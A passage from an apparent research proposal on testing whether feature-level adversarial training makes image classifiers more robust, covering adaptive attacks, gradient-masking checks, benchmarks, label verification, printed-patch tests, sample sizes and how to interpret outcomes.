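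To adapt the attack, the attacker has to consider how the classifier might be getting the right answers. If it may have learned to recognise BigGAN's traces, the attacker can compress or slightly blur the patches to remove them. If it may have learned that a tiger-like patch means "lion", the attacker can aim for other wrong classes or put the patch on real tigers. This takes skill, and researchers often don't do it well enough when they test their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, whose creators had tried to use adaptive attacks. Ideally, a separate team would attack the classifiers, at least initially without knowing how each was trained.

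The search also has to run long enough. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until doubling no longer improves the attack. For pixel-level attacks on ImageNet at 8/255, this usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. Ten 100-step BigGAN searches on each of 1,000 images would take about 170 GPU-hours per classifier at Dunn and colleagues' speed. The actual time would be shorter, because an image needs no more searches once one has succeeded.

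A weak attack can easily change the result. Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet classifiers with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. In 11 of their results, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On the same 1,000 images, one classifier was 2.4 points more accurate than another under PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

As well as trying an unlimited attack and attack images made on a similar classifier, testers should look for three other signs of gradient masking:

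- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients, such as Song, Go and Jung's search over written edits, succeeds where the gradient attack fails.
- Thousands of random edits to an image turn up a mistake that the search missed.

With feature-level attacks, the search can also fail because the gradient has to pass through the generator, and some attacks only approximate that part of the gradient. Before testing a defended classifier, the developer should therefore run the attack on an undefended one, where it ought to succeed nearly every time. If random rotations beat a gradient attack on the undefended classifier, as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiments, the gradient attack isn't strong enough to test a defence.

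The results should also cover several attack strengths, from barely noticeable to strong enough to change the true class. Accuracy should never increase as the allowed strength rises, because a stronger attacker can still make every weaker change.

### Existing benchmarks

No standard benchmark runs this experiment. MultiRobustBench comes closest in its scoring. It tests classifiers on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and divides a classifier's accuracy on each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. This resembles the 2019 score from ImageNet-UA, but MultiRobustBench reports both the average ratio and the worst one.

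Among the benchmark's 16 defended classifiers, the best average score was 67.8 out of 100, and the best worst-case score was 3.3. A defence can therefore do well on average but be nearly useless against someone who picks the right attack. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. Larger models won't necessarily do better. With perceptual training, the two smaller ResNets in one comparison generally scored higher than the two larger ones.

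The attacks in MultiRobustBench are less useful for this purpose. The benchmark covers only the small images of CIFAR-10, and its nine attacks consist of limited pixel changes, JPEG changes, warping, recolouring and perceptual attacks. None of them adds an object or searches an image generator. *CARBEN* is a leaderboard for attacks that apply several changes in sequence. This approach would be useful at a later stage, because a real attacker could combine a pasted object with a change of colour.

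A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative with use. *RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard for pixel-level robustness, warns that researchers have tested new attacks on the same few models so often that some attacks may fit those models too closely. Conversely, developers can choose training methods that happen to suit the published attacks. An outside team could help by keeping one family of attacks secret until all the training is finished.

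### Checking the labels of test images

Label errors can bias this test against the more robust classifier. The search has to change an image more to fool that classifier, so more of the attack's "successes" may be images whose true class has changed. People should check every image that a classifier gets wrong, without knowing which classifier it was, and the attacker should replace any image that fails the check with another attack on the same photo. If a classifier gets 500 of 1,000 images wrong, having three people check each one for five seconds would take about two hours of work in total. They should also check a sample of the images it gets right, since some of those may show a new class too.

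*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) provides a ready-made procedure for online studies, with tests for colour-blindness, comprehension and attention. Its 346 participants rated images from three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks, and noticed signs of editing for all six. Visible editing is acceptable here because an edited image can still have a clear label, so the procedure would need to ask a question such as "What does this show?" instead of "Has someone altered this?".

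Their definition of an attack also requires the classifier to have labelled the original image correctly. If the developer counts only those images, each classifier gets a slightly different test set. A simpler method is to test every classifier on the same photos and count any mistake on the original as a mistake under attack.

### Printed patches, real photos and copy/paste tests

The developer can also run a physical test, because attacks on digital files don't show what happens in front of a camera. This involves printing patches from the separate generator and photographing them beside real objects, then doing the same with harmless pictures of the same size. If the harmless pictures cause as many mistakes as the patches, the attack has no effect beyond that of placing a picture beside the object.

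The photos should vary in lighting, distance and image quality. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 60.9% with an adversarial patch to 12.5% when the image also contained impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Noise alone lowers accuracy too, so a test that combines the two also needs images with noise and no patch. Testing on unaltered but difficult photos, such as those in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, would show whether the training also helps when nobody is attacking.

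Copy/paste tests are especially relevant because the proposal began with one. A trained classifier might no longer mistake a bee for a fly when a traffic light is pasted into the photo, but still make many similar mistakes. The developer should therefore rerun the automated search by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell on each finished classifier, using new photos. On the original classifier, 6.9% of the selected patches worked at least half the time. If feature-level training cut this to 2% and the controls stayed near 6%, that would be strong evidence that the classifier had learned something general. Since the search relies on the classifier's own latents, training could make the search less effective without making the classifier more robust. To check for this, the developer should also test the feature-trained classifier on patches found by searching the controls.

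### How many images are needed?

Suppose that each of two classifiers faces 1,000 independent images and gets about half of them right. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. A measured gain of 3 points would be compatible with no gain at all. If the true gain were 4.4 points, the test would detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gain would have to be about 6.3 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,800 images per classifier, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 19,200.

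Using the same photos for both classifiers makes the test more precise, because some photos are easy or difficult for both. If one classifier is right and the other is wrong on 20% of 1,000 photos, the margin of error falls to about 2.8 points.

Universal patches have the opposite effect. If the 1,000 images share ten patches, one unusually strong patch affects 100 of them. Suppose the results for two images with the same patch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large, and the margin grows from 4.4 to 14.5 points. With 200 patches on five images each, the margin would be only 5.2 points. Making more patches is therefore much better than pasting the same ones into more photos.

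Training results also vary from run to run. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports spreads of up to one point for its ImageNet results, presumably across repeated runs. With a one-point spread, comparing a single run of each method would raise the margin of error from 4.4 to 5.2 points, however carefully the testers choose the images. Three runs of each method would remove most of that increase.

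The developer should choose the main comparison before running the experiment. If there is no real effect, 20 independent comparisons still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. A sensible main result would be the average of Δ_k over the left-out families, measured against the strongest control. The developer should also report Δ_k for the worst family.

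### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | Effect on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on most left-out families, with new generators and adapted attacks, and beats every control | Supports it | The classifier has learned something that carries over to other kinds of change |
| The same, and new copy/paste searches and printed patches also succeed less often | Supports it strongly | The benefit extends to real objects and photos |
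| Accuracy rises only on families in the training set | Weakens it | The training protects against known attacks, which may still be worth having |
| Accuracy rises on a left-out family only when the attacks come from the training generator | Weakens it | The classifier has probably learned that generator's traces |
| Random edits or unedited generated images do just as well | Weakens it | Searching for attacks adds computation but no benefit |
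| Pixel-level training, a larger classifier or latent training does just as well | Weakens it | The same robustness is available without making feature-level attacks |
| The gain disappears with more steps, new starting points or an attack without gradients | Weakens it | The original attack was too weak, possibly because of gradient masking |
| The average over left-out families rises, but the worst family doesn't improve | Leaves it open | The training helps against some new attacks, but an attacker can choose another |
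| Robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls | Leaves it open | The methods need a comparison at equal clean accuracy |
| The gain is 3 points with a margin of 4.4 | Leaves it open | The test needs more images, patches or training runs |
| People disagree about the labels of many test images | Leaves it open | Some of the classifier's mistakes may be correct answers |
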